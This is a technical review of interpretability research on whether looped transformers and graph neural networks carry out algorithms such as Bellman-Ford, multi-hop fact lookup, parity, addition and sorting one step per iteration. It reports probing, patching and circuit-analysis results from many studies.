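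Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, combine loops with written tokens in a construction where each iteration performs one transition of a simple machine that keeps its data in queues. With eight iterations per token, the model would write down only every eighth state of the machine, so the text would be an eighth as long. The length of a model's written reasoning may therefore be a poor measure of how much serial computation it did. Zhou and Lu assume that the stored states of earlier positions are already correct when generation begins, and do not prove that the model could compute them by reading an ordinary prompt.

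### Graph networks that learn Bellman-Ford

A graph neural network gives every node a vector and updates it using the vectors of neighbouring nodes. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, studied networks with this layer:

new h(v) = f_up( min over neighbours u of f_agg(h(u), w(u, v)), h(v) )

Here h(v) is the vector at node v, w(u, v) is the length of an edge, and f_agg and f_up are small trained networks. The neighbours include v itself, at distance zero. If f_agg adds its two inputs and f_up passes on the minimum, the layer performs one round of Bellman-Ford.

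This architecture has the minimum operation and the graph's edges built in, so the model has to learn only addition and copying. Information also moves along just one edge per layer, so a layer cannot perform two rounds. A transformer has no built-in minimum, and its attention can connect any two positions.

Nerem and colleagues penalize every non-zero weight. They prove that if a network comes close enough to the lowest possible penalized loss on a particular small set of graphs, it computes K rounds of Bellman-Ford almost exactly on graphs of any size. (The total edge length must stay below the number that stands for infinity.)

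The proof counts non-zero weights. If the network has L layers, and f_agg and f_up have m layers each, then K rounds of Bellman-Ford need only mL + mK + K non-zero weights, and no network with fewer can fit the training graphs. For K = 2, L = 2 and m = 2, the count is 4 + 4 + 2 = 10. A network this sparse passes a single number from layer to layer. Each round then consists of adding a multiple of the edge length, taking the minimum and rescaling, and the training graphs determine the multiples.

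The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach such a low loss. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to smaller training sets and to a penalty that gradient descent can minimize, but the extended result also assumes a low final loss.

In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues penalized the absolute size of the weights instead of counting them. They trained a two-layer network on two rounds of Bellman-Ford and tested it on graphs of up to 200 nodes. Its test error was 0.006, compared with 0.288 for a network trained without the penalty. The penalized network stored its intermediate distances multiplied by a constant, and the second layer undid this scaling. If the constant were 2, A and B in the five-node example would hold 8 and 2 after the first layer instead of 4 and 1.

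Nerem and colleagues then applied each trained network three times to compute six rounds. On graphs of 1,000 nodes, the sparse network's error was 0.0041, about the same as its 0.0035 after one application. The other network's error rose from 0.0183 to 0.0951. The sparse network therefore works as the block of a loop, but each iteration performs two rounds because they trained it on two. They also included training examples that began partway through Bellman-Ford, to train the network to continue from partial results.

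### The ten-weight circuit

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) repeated this training and searched the trained network for the algorithm. Its method, attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if one connection carried its value from a corrupted input. To corrupt the input, it set all edge lengths to zero and swapped the starting values of the source and the other nodes. It then joined the most important connections into complete paths from input to output.

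The method picked out ten of the 18,240 connections, the number that the proof predicts. With only these ten, the network had a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Without them, the error rose to about 21,871. This is strong evidence that the network computes its answers by Bellman-Ford. However, ranking connections by the size of their weights found the same ten, so the penalty had already made the algorithm easy to see. The full network worked on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but it still relied on a larger circuit then, and the ten connections did not work alone until about 3,000 passes.

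He and colleagues also trained a network to simultaneously find shortest distances and decide which nodes the source can reach. It decided reachability perfectly on the test graphs, but it used its internal distances instead of the breadth-first search they had intended. It multiplied each node's distance by about −0.29, added 2.65 and checked the sign. This works because unreached nodes start with a distance of 1,000, but it would give the wrong answer for a reachable node that was far enough away.

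The two layers in these networks have separate weights, so neither network is looped. He and colleagues also studied one network that applies shared layers repeatedly. It was trained on seven graph algorithms, including Bellman-Ford, on which it scored 82.55% in testing. Its circuits for Bellman-Ford and Dijkstra's algorithm overlapped strongly. The analysis compared algorithms with one another but did not match the network's iterations with the rounds of an algorithm.

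### Bellman-Ford with attention instead of a minimum

In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) used graph attention networks, which are closer to transformers. Each node combines information from its neighbours by attention instead of taking a minimum, and attends only to the nodes it is connected to. Saldyt and Kambhampati first wrote Bellman-Ford directly into the weights, a method they call neural compilation. Their smallest version has about 500 parameters and stores four numbers per node: its distance, whether the search has reached it, the previous node on its path, and its label. Large negative weights make attention select the neighbour that offers the shortest total distance.

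They had to change the architecture to do this conveniently. In the standard version, edge lengths affect the attention weight a node gives each neighbour but not the values it receives, so the network has no natural way to add up distances.

Over at least 128 training runs, standard networks averaged 86.59% accuracy on graphs larger than those in training, and the best reached 92.24%. The networks also learned to predict the algorithm's intermediate results, but these predictions were good only in the early iterations. Their attention patterns resembled the compiled version's at first and then diverged. Across training runs, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network followed Bellman-Ford. The poor predictions alone would be weak evidence that the networks departed from the algorithm, for the same reason as with the logit lens, but the attention patterns also suggest that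 they did.

These results support the view that each iteration performs one step less strongly than those of Nerem and colleagues. The missing minimum may not be the only reason, because the experiments also differ in their training data and in the use of a sparsity penalty. Transformers trained on shortest paths can also learn a different method. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that two-layer untied transformers chose edges by comparing learned vectors related to the graph's overall structure, with no sign of Bellman-Ford's round-by-round updates. However, two layers leave little room for many rounds.

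As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reverse-engineered Bellman-Ford in a trained looped transformer. The closest work, by Sesodia and colleagues and in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), examines looped transformers that walk around cycles. Each node on a cycle has only one successor, so the model never has to compare two routes.

### What weights can express and what training finds

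Saldyt and Kambhampati trained their smallest Bellman-Ford network from 1,024 random starting points. With the changes that made compilation easier, the networks averaged 74.38% accuracy and the best reached 88.77%, even though some weights solve the task perfectly. Training can also move a network away from a perfect solution. When they trained compiled networks further, average accuracy fell to about 81%, though some runs stayed close to 100%.

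Back de Luca and Fountoulakis offer one explanation. Their comparisons switch abruptly between true and false, which requires very large weights when ε is small. The loss is then low only in a narrow region around the right weights, which is hard to find by gradient descent. A smaller ε lets the model distinguish closer distances but makes the weights harder to learn.

A lack of feedback on intermediate results may also be an obstacle. Zhou and Lu conjecture that if a model writes down only some of the machine's states, ordinary language-model training may not teach it the states in between. But such feedback isn't always necessary or sufficient. Saldyt and Kambhampati's networks averaged 90.14% on Bellman-Ford when trained without it. On depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before turning back, they averaged below 17% with or without it. Saldyt and Kambhampati suspect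 that training favours algorithms that can do much of their work in parallel, and depth-first search is not thought to be one of them.

Training can provably find an algorithm under restrictive conditions. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that infinitely wide graph networks can learn Bellman-Ford exactly when trained on instructions for the individual updates. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer without a loop can learn depth-first search if its first layer is fixed in advance and the training graphs follow a special symmetric design.

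The clearest positive result for looped transformers concerns linear regression. The prompt gives example inputs and outputs related by a linear rule, and the model must predict the output for a new input. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Gatmiry and colleagues that a looped transformer trained on this task performs exactly one gradient descent update per iteration. This update needs only sums and products, not the abrupt comparisons that make the weights for Dijkstra's algorithm hard to learn.

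## Trained models that walk a graph about one hop per iteration

The best evidence so far that trained looped transformers can work step by step comes from walking around a cycle, where each hop is one step.

### Up to fifteen hops around sixteen nodes

Sesodia and colleagues gave their models the edges of a random 16-node cycle in shuffled order, then a start node and a number of hops, H, between 1 and 15. The models had to output the node H hops after the start. Training scored only the final layer's next-token predictions, with no supervision on the nodes in between. The first 7,000 updates used only one-hop questions. The range then widened to 15 hops by update 30,000, and training ended at update 100,000. The models had no input injection, prelude or coda.

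Sesodia and colleagues counted a training run as successful if accuracy reached 80% at every number of hops. At a learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) of 0.001, a four-layer block run for eight iterations succeeded in all five seeds. An untied 32-layer transformer, with the same effective depth and about eight times the parameters, never succeeded. No model with an effective depth of eight or less solved the task. Among the other looped models with an effective depth of 32, a two-layer block run for 16 iterations and an eight-layer block run for four each succeeded in at least four seeds, but a 16-layer block run for two always failed.

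The gap between the looped and untied models nearly closed at a learning rate of 0.0003, where the untied model succeeded in four of five seeds and the looped model again succeeded in all five. At 0.0001, each succeeded in only one seed. The untied model also succeeded in two of five seeds at the original rate when Sesodia and colleagues added a training loss after layers 8, 16 and 24. So the untied transformer can represent a solution, but it learns one under fewer training conditions.

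Weight tying may not be the only reason. The looped models started training with the output weights of every attention and feed-forward component set to zero, while the untied models used ordinary starting values. These zero weights make each layer pass its input through unchanged at first, which helps stabilize very deep networks. An untied model with the same starting weights might have trained better at the higher learning rate.

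Both the looped and untied models did poorly on 32-node cycles, where none of the questions has a shorter route backwards. Three seeds of the looped model solved chains of up to six, zero and one hops, while each of the untied model's three seeds solved only one hop.

### Where the intermediate nodes appear

Sesodia and colleagues applied linear probes to the hidden state at the position just before the answer. The table shows the first layer at which a probe could decode each node on four-hop questions, for one seed of each model. The first two models used a learning rate of 0.0003, and the third used 0.001.

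| Model | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, four layers × eight iterations | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Untied, 32 layers | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Untied, 32 layers, with extra losses | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

The nodes of the walk became decodable in the looped model's second, third, fourth and fifth iterations. In the ordinary untied model, nothing was decodable until layer 26, and then the whole walk became decodable within five layers. The untied model may have been working on the walk earlier at other positions, which these probes did not examine, or in a form they could not decode. Training with the extra losses made the walk gradual in the untied model too, so weight tying is not the only way to get a gradual walk.

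Sesodia and colleagues tested whether a hop always takes one iteration by comparing three iteration budgets on eight-hop questions, using only seeds with at least 95% accuracy.

With 16 iterations of a two-layer block, two of three seeds advanced about one hop per iteration. They finished by iteration 12, and no further nodes appeared in the remaining iterations. In the third seed, whose middle hops the probes could not decode, the answer became readable by iteration 10.

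With eight iterations of a four-layer block, the models trained from all three seeds completed about one hop per iteration. The first hop took about two iterations, but a later iteration made up for the delay by completing two hops.

With four iterations of an eight-layer block, both seeds packed several hops into single iterations and reached the answer in the last one.

The three cases differ less in hops per layer than in hops per iteration. Eight hops took up to 24 layers in the first case and up to 32 in the other two. The close match between hops and iterations in the middle case may therefore partly result from using a four-layer block and an eight-hop question.

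On a 16-node cycle, twelve hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back, so the models could have answered some questions in fewer hops by walking backwards. One seed with the two-layer block still walked forwards. Probes decoded all twelve forward nodes with a peak selectivity of at least 0.92, compared with 0.29 for the nodes on the backward route. This is good evidence that the model walks forwards through the graph, because finding the answer does not require representing the nodes on the longer route.

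In most seeds, these results support the weakest sense of correspondence, that intermediate results are readable. They count against strict uniformity, since some iterations complete no hop and others complete two. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* also found walks of about one and about two nodes per iteration in the same trained model. The uneven start does not seem to depend on giving the block an input that identifies the current iteration. When Sesodia and colleagues removed that input, three of four seeds still solved the task, and their hops still appeared in order. They did not test whether models that complete several hops per iteration can walk further when given more iterations than in training.

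### Whether the model uses the node it has reached

In one seed with the four-layer block, the logit lens followed the walk. The model's output head gave the fourth node a probability of 0.53 after the fourth iteration and the seventh node a probability of 1.00 after the seventh. The head never gave more than 0.10 to nodes that the walk had passed, although probes could still decode those nodes for about two more iterations.

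This happened in only one seed for each iteration budget. In the other seeds the head showed only the final answer, although probes found the intermediate nodes in most of those models. If the lens shows no intermediate nodes, that is therefore only weak evidence against a hop-by-hop walk, and an observer could not rely on the lens to monitor such a model's progress.

Activation patching gave a stronger result. Sesodia and colleagues used pairs of prompts that had the same cycle and asked for six hops but started at different nodes. They copied the model's state from one prompt, the donor, into the other at the two positions that produce the digits of the answer. In two of the three seeds they highlight, copying the state after the second iteration always produced the donor's answer. In the third, it always did so only when they copied it after the sixth iteration. A fourth seed gave the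 donor's answer in 97% of cases when they copied the state after the second iteration. The fifth, which often answered wrongly even without a patch, never exceeded 70%.

Sesodia and colleagues conclude that the model completes whichever walk its state holds. The timing is consistent with this, since the probes had found little more than the first hop after two iterations. But the early-answer model described earlier would also pass this test, so the test using a donor with a different cycle is more demanding.

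The models rarely continued from the donor's node along the edges in their own prompt. The node this would have led to appeared in at most 19% of cases in one of the five seeds with the four-layer block, and at or below chance, about 6%, in the other four. No seed with the two-layer block did better than chance. The state must therefore contain something tied to the donor's graph. It might, for example, mark the current node by its edge's place in the shuffled list, which would be useless in a prompt with a different list. Or other positions might have joined several edges in advance, so that the copied state already included parts of the donor's route.

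The evidence for the second sense of correspondence is incomplete. The model's answer depends on the states in which probes find the walk, but the experiments do not show that the model reads the current node from those states and looks up its successor, as the algorithm would.

### Walking through facts stored in the weights

Kohli and colleagues removed the graph from the prompt, so their models had to learn its edges as facts during training and then combine them. They illustrate this with the phrase "the spouse of the performer of Imagine". The first hop leads from the song to John Lennon, and the second from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The experiments used artificial entities and relations, so the models could not know any of the facts beforehand.

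For two-hop questions, Kohli and colleagues generated 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities. They trained the models on every fact individually and on 273,600 two-hop questions built from 95% of the facts. The hardest test questions each combined two facts from the remaining 5%, which the models had seen only individually. A four-layer block applied once never learned to answer them. With two iterations, it learned to after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four, it needed about 2,000.

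The model learned in three phases. In the first, it memorized the training questions, and the logit lens could not reliably find the bridge entity. In the second, after much more training, it began to answer new questions built from familiar combinations of facts. By then the bridge was readable at the position of the first relation, and the answer became readable later in the computation. In the third, the model became able to combine facts it had never used in a two-hop question. An untied eight-layer model completed only the first two phases. On the hardest questions, it found the bridge but not the answer.

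A second set of experiments used longer chains, on a graph of 200 entities and ten relations. Training began with two-hop questions and added another hop whenever accuracy on the current length passed 95%. One model needed more than 1.3 million updates to master four hops, but once it had found a way to combine facts, it extended that method to 19 hops with comparatively few more updates.

Models could learn more hops than they had iterations. A model trained with six iterations learned 13 hops, and one trained with eight learned 16, so their iterations must have covered about two hops on average.

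More iterations at test time extended the range further. The six-iteration model reached 17 hops and the eight-iteration model reached 24. Some of this difference came from training the eight-iteration model on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues trained both models on at most 12 hops, the models reached 14 and 19. Models trained with four or fewer iterations did not improve when run for more iterations.

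Even in the successful models, extra iterations eventually stopped helping. Kohli and colleagues measured the margin between the correct answer's score and that of its closest competitor. With more iterations, this margin rose to a peak and then fell, an effect called overthinking. The peak was lower for longer chains. One model was trained with two to eight iterations, chosen at random for each batch, and running it beyond 15 iterations brought no further improvement on longer chains. If every iteration performed an exact step and the model stopped changing its state at the end of the chain, extra iterations would do no harm. The decline shows that the learned operation is only approximately right, or that the model has no reliable way to stay at the answer.

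### Patching a chain of stored facts

In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (November 2026), Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues examined the trained models that Kohli and colleagues had released. They also trained more models from other random seeds. The four six-iteration models, including the released one, reached between 14 and 17 hops when run for longer, so the original figure of 17 is at the top of the range.

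Probes detected the bridge entities in the order of the chain. On ten-hop questions, the six-iteration model had typically resolved no hops at the start of its first iteration, one by the start of the second, three by the third, five by the fourth and eight by the fifth. It therefore resolved one to three hops in each of its first four iterations, rather than exactly one.

Massoli and colleagues then changed the entity at the frontier. They took a donor question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, and copied only the part of its state that their probe used to tell entities apart. They made the change only at the position of the relation leading to the entity. When they did this at the start of the second to fifth iterations, the model gave the donor's final answer in 79% to 97% of cases, compared with 10% to 21% when they copied a random part of the same size.

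This test avoids the main weakness of the same-cycle patches, because the copied state could not have contained the donor's final answer. That answer depends on the remaining relations, which come later in the question, and each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The model must have combined the new entity with those relations afterwards.

The patches also changed entities further along the chain. For patches in the second to fourth iterations, probes found the next two entities on the donor's chain after one more iteration in 81% to 98% of cases. They found the third in 31% to 71% of cases, and the fourth was almost unaffected. So the change spread along the chain at about the same pace as the frontier.

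Massoli and colleagues patched in states from other questions that had reached the same entity through different relations, and the model still gave its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. The state represented the entity itself, regardless of the route to it, as an algorithm for following the chain would require.

Together these results are the best evidence that a trained looped transformer uses its intermediate results as the algorithm prescribes, though they come from one trained model and ten-hop questions. The probes found the entities at the positions of the relations. The logit lens at the answer position would have missed most of this computation, because the output head there rarely showed any entity before the last two in the chain.

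### An untied transformer that climbs a tree

A transformer can also learn to take one step per layer without sharing weights between layers. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained an untied six-layer model to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed the edges in shuffled order and named the root and the goal, which was a leaf. The model wrote the correct path from the root to the goal on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

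To choose the first move from the root, the model works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is R → A → B → G, where R is the root and G is the goal. The first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of its end, so the position for B in the edge from A also holds A. It also copies the goal to the position where the model will write its answer. The attention head in the second layer finds the edge that ends at G and retrieves B. The third layer uses B to find A, and the fourth uses A to find R. This identifies A as the right move from R. With six layers, the model can trace back five edges this way.

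Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by replacing each attention head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head only supplies that node, the exchange should make no difference. The model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges. Because the exchanges worked between different graphs, they are stronger evidence for a particular step than the different-cycle patches of Sesodia and colleagues. However, those patches replaced the whole state at two positions, not just one head's output.

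On longer paths the model does several climbs in parallel, each starting from a different node. It runs them at commas and other positions whose contents it no longer needs, which serve as working memory. The last layers join the partial paths. A linear probe could recover these partial paths with an F1 score of about 93 out of 100 (F1 combines missed and false detections). Replacing the states at the working-memory positions had no effect on paths of up to four edges and little effect at five, but a large effect on longer ones. When the model cannot complete a path, it favours children of the current node that are not leaves.

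The late appearance of nodes in Sesodia and colleagues' untied model is therefore hard to interpret, because a probe at the answer position would miss partial paths stored elsewhere. The two models also differed in how many layers they had relative to the length of the paths. Brinkmann and colleagues' model had only six layers for paths that could be much longer than six hops, so it could not leave many layers unused. The untied model had 32 layers, far more than it needed for eight hops.

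### What weight tying adds to depth

Step-by-step computation does not require weight tying, since an untied transformer can learn the same step in each of several layers. But it has to learn the step separately in each layer, and it has no further copies of the step to use on longer problems. Kohli and colleagues trained untied models with 8, 16 and 24 layers on their multi-hop questions. These models learned longer chains than a four-layer model, but shorter ones than looped models of equal effective depth. They did not generalize to chains longer than those in training.

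Tying also helps with stored facts, because every iteration of a looped transformer can use the same ones. An untied model needs the fact for the second hop in its later layers, after it has found the bridge. If that fact appeared only on its own in training, the model may have stored it in the early layers, where the second hop can't use it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, 2024) had already found that transformers failed to combine facts in this situation, and suggested sharing knowledge across layers.

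Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested this explanation with an eight-layer model whose layers did not share weights. Its accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own in training. The upper layers had never learned to look up such facts, because on single facts they mostly converted a finished answer into an output. When the top four layers shared weights with the bottom four, accuracy rose to 97% if only the second fact had been trained this way, and to 84% if both had. The bridge entity's state as it entered the second pass also came to resemble its state when it appeared in a prompt.

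The researchers also found a remedy that did not involve tying weights. They trained the untied model's upper layers to look up the missing facts from hidden states, which substantially improved its answers to the same kinds of question without training on any new two-hop examples. The model needs a second lookup that works on the output of the first, and sharing weights encourages this but does not ensure it.

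*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped transformer with two iterations, one for each hop. After the first iteration, the output head gave the correct bridge entity a probability of essentially 1. But the model correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about the graph whose facts it had practised combining, and 8.3% of those about a second graph whose facts it had seen only individually. This second test was harder than the one Kohli and colleagues used, which held back 5% of the facts in a single graph.

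The first iteration had computed the bridge entity, but the second could not use it properly because the state pointed in a rather different direction from the vector that represents the same entity in a prompt. The block had learned to look up facts using the prompt vector. When Fu and colleagues replaced the state with an equal mixture of itself and that vector, without further training, accuracy on both graphs rose to nearly 100%. The same block could therefore carry out both hops, but only if the first iteration produced its result in a form the second could use.

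## Arithmetic and sorting

Parity, addition and sorting each have a textbook method that takes one small step at a time, and a parallel method that finishes much sooner. A looped transformer could learn either, so a correct answer is little evidence of what the iterations do.

### Serial and parallel methods

The serial method for finding the parity of a string of bits keeps a running bit and flips it at every 1. On 1011 the running bit goes 1, 1, 0, 1, so four bits take four steps. The parallel method finds the parity of neighbouring pairs, then combines the pairs into fours, and so on, which takes six rounds for 40 bits. Zhang and colleagues note that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute parity at any length, but that such solutions are hard to learn in a form that works on strings longer than those in training.

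In binary addition, each column adds two bits, aᵢ and bᵢ, and a carry cᵢ from the column to its right. *A Theory of Nested Cascading in Directed Logic* (2026) gives the rules of the ripple-carry adder, which works from right to left:

sᵢ = aᵢ ⊕ bᵢ ⊕ cᵢ

cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if at least two of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are 1, and 0 otherwise

Here sᵢ is the answer bit, and ⊕ (XOR) gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Each carry depends on the one before, so adding n columns takes n steps.

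A carry look-ahead adder avoids this wait. A column with two 1s always sends out a carry, a column with two 0s never does, and a column with one of each passes on any carry it receives. Any pair of neighbouring columns also behaves in one of these three ways, so the adder can combine columns into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. *HALOC-AxA* (2025) notes that the delay then grows only with log n.

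The simplest serial sorting method is bubble sort, which *Loop invariants* (2012) describes as repeated scans that swap neighbours in the wrong order. One pass turns 3, 1, 4, 2 into 1, 3, 2, 4, and a second gives 1, 2, 3, 4. A parallel method compares every number with all the others at once. The 3 is larger than two of the others, so it belongs in third place. This method suits a transformer well because attention can connect every position with every other.

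### Adding 6 and 3

In binary, 6 + 3 = 9 is 0110 + 0011 = 1001. The table shows the expected readout from a looped transformer using each of two serial methods. The first computes one column and its carry per iteration. The second adds all the columns at once without their carries, then shifts the carries one column to the left and adds them in the next iteration.

| After iteration | One column at a time: answer | One column at a time: carry | All columns: partial sum | All columns: carries to add |
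|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _ _ _ 1 | 0 | 0101 | 0100 |
| 2 | _ _ 0 1 | 1 | 0001 | 1000 |
| 3 | _ 0 0 1 | 1 | 1001 | 0000 |
| 4 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 | 1001 | 0000 |

In the all-columns method, the partial sum and the carries always add up to 9 (5 + 4, then 1 + 8, then 9 + 0). The partial sums 5 and 1 are temporary errors, like C = 5 in the Bellman-Ford example, and finding them in a hidden state would help identify the method. The column-by-column method always takes n iterations, while the all-columns method needs only one for a sum without carries, such as 0101 + 1010.

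A look-ahead adder would produce different intermediate results. After one round of combining columns, it would have computed that the right-hand pair sends out a carry and the left-hand pair does not.

### One iteration per symbol

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, introduced the recipe of matching the number of iterations to the length of the input. They began by defining a class of tasks, using an existing programming language called RASP-L. A transformer of fixed depth can carry out any RASP-L program, but the language has no loops. A task belongs to the new class, n-RASP-L, if these stages solve it:

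prepare the input → repeat one operation P′ for T(n) iterations → tidy up the output

Each stage must be a RASP-L program, and T(n) depends only on the input length n. Fan and colleagues wrote programs of this kind for three tasks:

- For parity, P′ shifts the string one place to the right and XORs it with the partial answer. The answer position therefore takes in one bit per iteration, starting from the end of the string, and T(n) = n.
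- For copying, P′ shifts the string one place to the right until it reaches the answer positions, so again T(n) = n.
- For addition, P′ is the all-columns method, and T(n) = n + 1.

They then trained looped transformers on strings and numbers of up to about 20 symbols, giving each input n iterations and scoring only the final answer. The models used input injection and had no position embeddings. The models produced the whole answer at once, so they could not use earlier digits as notes. The researchers hoped that varying the length would encourage a reusable operation, since the same block must finish a five-bit string in five iterations and a six-bit string in six, which it can do by processing one bit per iteration.

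The parity models remained almost perfect on strings of more than 40 bits. The addition and copying models were almost perfect on inputs ten symbols longer than those in training. Untied transformers trained to predict one token at a time failed at that length, although they had 20 times as many layers as the looped block. Looping with a fixed 20 iterations improved on the untied models for addition and copying, but less than matching iterations to length did.

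This evidence is entirely behavioural. Fan and colleagues measured accuracy and loss after each iteration but did not probe or patch the hidden states. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* points out that training on only the final answer does not require any particular sequence of intermediate results.

High accuracy on random sums is also weak evidence that a model can propagate a carry across many columns. Only about 1 in 200 random sums of two 30-bit numbers has a carry that passes through ten or more further columns, so a model that got only those sums wrong would still score over 99%.

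The trained models also behaved differently from the hand-written programs when they ran for longer than necessary. The addition and copying models held their answers for some time, even though every extra iteration of the corresponding programs shifts the answer out of place. The parity models did not hold their answers, even though extra iterations of the parity program bring in only zeros and leave the answer unchanged. The models must therefore have learned something other than these exact programs, though they may still have processed one symbol per iteration.

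### A four-iteration cycle in parity

Kaissis and colleagues trained a parity model with Fan and colleagues' recipe and tried step-decomposed influence on it. The model had a single shared block with input injection. Training lengths grew from 2 to 21 bits, and the model then answered every 40-bit test string correctly. On the input 0101…, its influence scores and hidden state both followed a four-iteration cycle.

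The cycle was quite regular. Hidden states four iterations apart had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The model's preference for one answer over the other also rose and fell every four iterations. Apart from a brief delay at the start, each of the four clusters of hidden states almost always led to the same next cluster. The model behaved like a small finite-state machine, which moves among a few states according to fixed rules.

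Running parity needs only two states, odd and even. The other two may arise because the hidden state also records the latest bit. On 0101…, the combinations of bit and parity would then cycle through (0, even), (1, odd), (0, odd) and (1, even).

The four-iteration cycle fits one bit per iteration better than two or three. With two bits per iteration, each pair 01 would flip the parity, so the parity would repeat every two iterations. Three bits per iteration would also produce a four-iteration cycle, but the model would have processed every bit by iteration 14, and the influence scores kept oscillating until iteration 40. The direction in which the model reads the string is less clear, since reading an alternating string backwards produces the same cycle.

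The evidence is weaker for other inputs. The lookup table's 93% accuracy on general strings shows that the final state usually falls in a cluster that matches the answer, but not that every earlier iteration updated a running parity. Kaissis and colleagues also observed the states without changing them. A direct test would be to replace the state halfway through with one of the opposite parity and check whether the final answer flips. Processing one bit per iteration may also not be typical. Zhang and colleagues measured about 1.5 positions per iteration in parity models that also had one iteration per bit, though their models had to give an answer at every position.

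### Long additions with few iterations

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, argued that transformers add poorly mainly because they fail to track which digits belong in the same column. Their remedy, Abacus Embeddings, adds a learned vector to each digit for its position in the number. They trained models on numbers of up to 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 100 digits. With these embeddings, standard transformers scored 92.9% on sums longer than those in training, and looped transformers with input injection scored 99.1%.

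The most accurate design with an effective depth of 16 was an eight-layer block applied twice. Two iterations are too few to resolve 100 carries one at a time, but the models don't need to, because they write the answer digit by digit, starting with the units. If a column contains 7 and 2 and the model has written 0 below them, a carry must have come in and another must go out. If it has written 9, there was no carry. The model can work out each carry from the previous column alone, so the serial work can happen across written digits rather than across iterations.

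McLeish and colleagues examined individual iterations in one example, a 100-digit sum solved by a single layer applied 16 times. They applied the output head after each iteration and plotted the predictions for several digits. The predictions improved and then stayed fixed, even beyond 16 iterations. This pattern is compatible with a carry calculation, but also with gradual refinement of each digit.

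The evidence is clearer for a different kind of network, in which information spreads only locally. *NCPU* (2026) trained such a network and recorded when each output bit became permanently correct. Bits that needed no carry settled after 6 to 9 updates, while those at the end of an eight-bit chain of carries took 33 to 35. Each extra bit in the chain added about 3.5 updates. When the researchers removed one channel of the hidden state from an eight-bit model, 90% of sums without carries stayed correct, but only 18% of those with chains of three or more bits did. Both results suggest that a carry travels through this network, though it takes several updates to cross each bit.

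*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) used patching to test carries in a transformer that multiplies. The researchers copied hidden states between problems with different carries and measured how often the output digit changed by the corresponding amount. No comparable test of addition in a looped transformer appears to have been published. Such a test would need sums with long chains of carries and patches at successive iterations.

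### Sorting

The published evidence on sorting in looped transformers appears to consist only of accuracy scores. McLeish and colleagues trained models on lists of up to ten numbers with up to ten digits each. Each number had a label, and the models had to write the labels in order from the smallest number to the largest. On test lists of up to 30 numbers with up to 30 digits, the looped model sorted 2.60% of lists perfectly, compared with 4.48% for a standard transformer. The looped model identified the smallest number more often (68.51% against 49.73%). These results do not show whether any iteration performed a pass of swaps, or even whether the looped model used a different method from the standard one.

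Untied transformers can sort without making repeated passes. In *Recursion of Thought* (2023), a transformer that wrote no intermediate steps learned to sort 64 three-digit numbers perfectly. It learned much faster than a model trained to write out the recursive steps of merge sort, which sorts by merging shorter sorted lists.

Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer untied transformers to write 16 integers in ascending order. Depending on its starting weights, each model learned one of two methods, neither of which swaps neighbouring numbers. Some models used a single attention layer, which attended from the number just written to the next larger number in the input. These models still sorted perfectly when the researchers removed the second attention layer. In the other models, the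 first layer seemed to narrow the range in which the next number could lie, and the second selected the number. Their accuracy fell to about zero without the second attention layer.

Only the two-layer method worked on longer lists. Longer lists drawn from the same range of integers have smaller gaps between neighbouring values, and the single-layer method failed even on short lists of consecutive integers. A model can therefore perform well on longer lists without using anything like bubble sort.

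The closest evidence about individual iterations comes from graph neural networks trained on the benchmark from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022). The benchmark covers classical algorithms, including several for sorting, and provides their correct intermediate states, called hints. The standard network applies the same weights repeatedly, much as a looped transformer does, and is trained to predict both the hints and the final answer.

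Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained this network on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one number at a time. They decoded an answer after every iteration for 64 lists of 16 numbers. The answer was sorted for 13 lists after three iterations and for 32 after four. Insertion sort finished none of the lists before step 14. The network also predicted the hints poorly throughout. Mylonas and Spyropoulos caution that early answers do not show which method the network used, but these results are good evidence that it did not follow insertion sort. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained without hints also drifted towards parallel methods.

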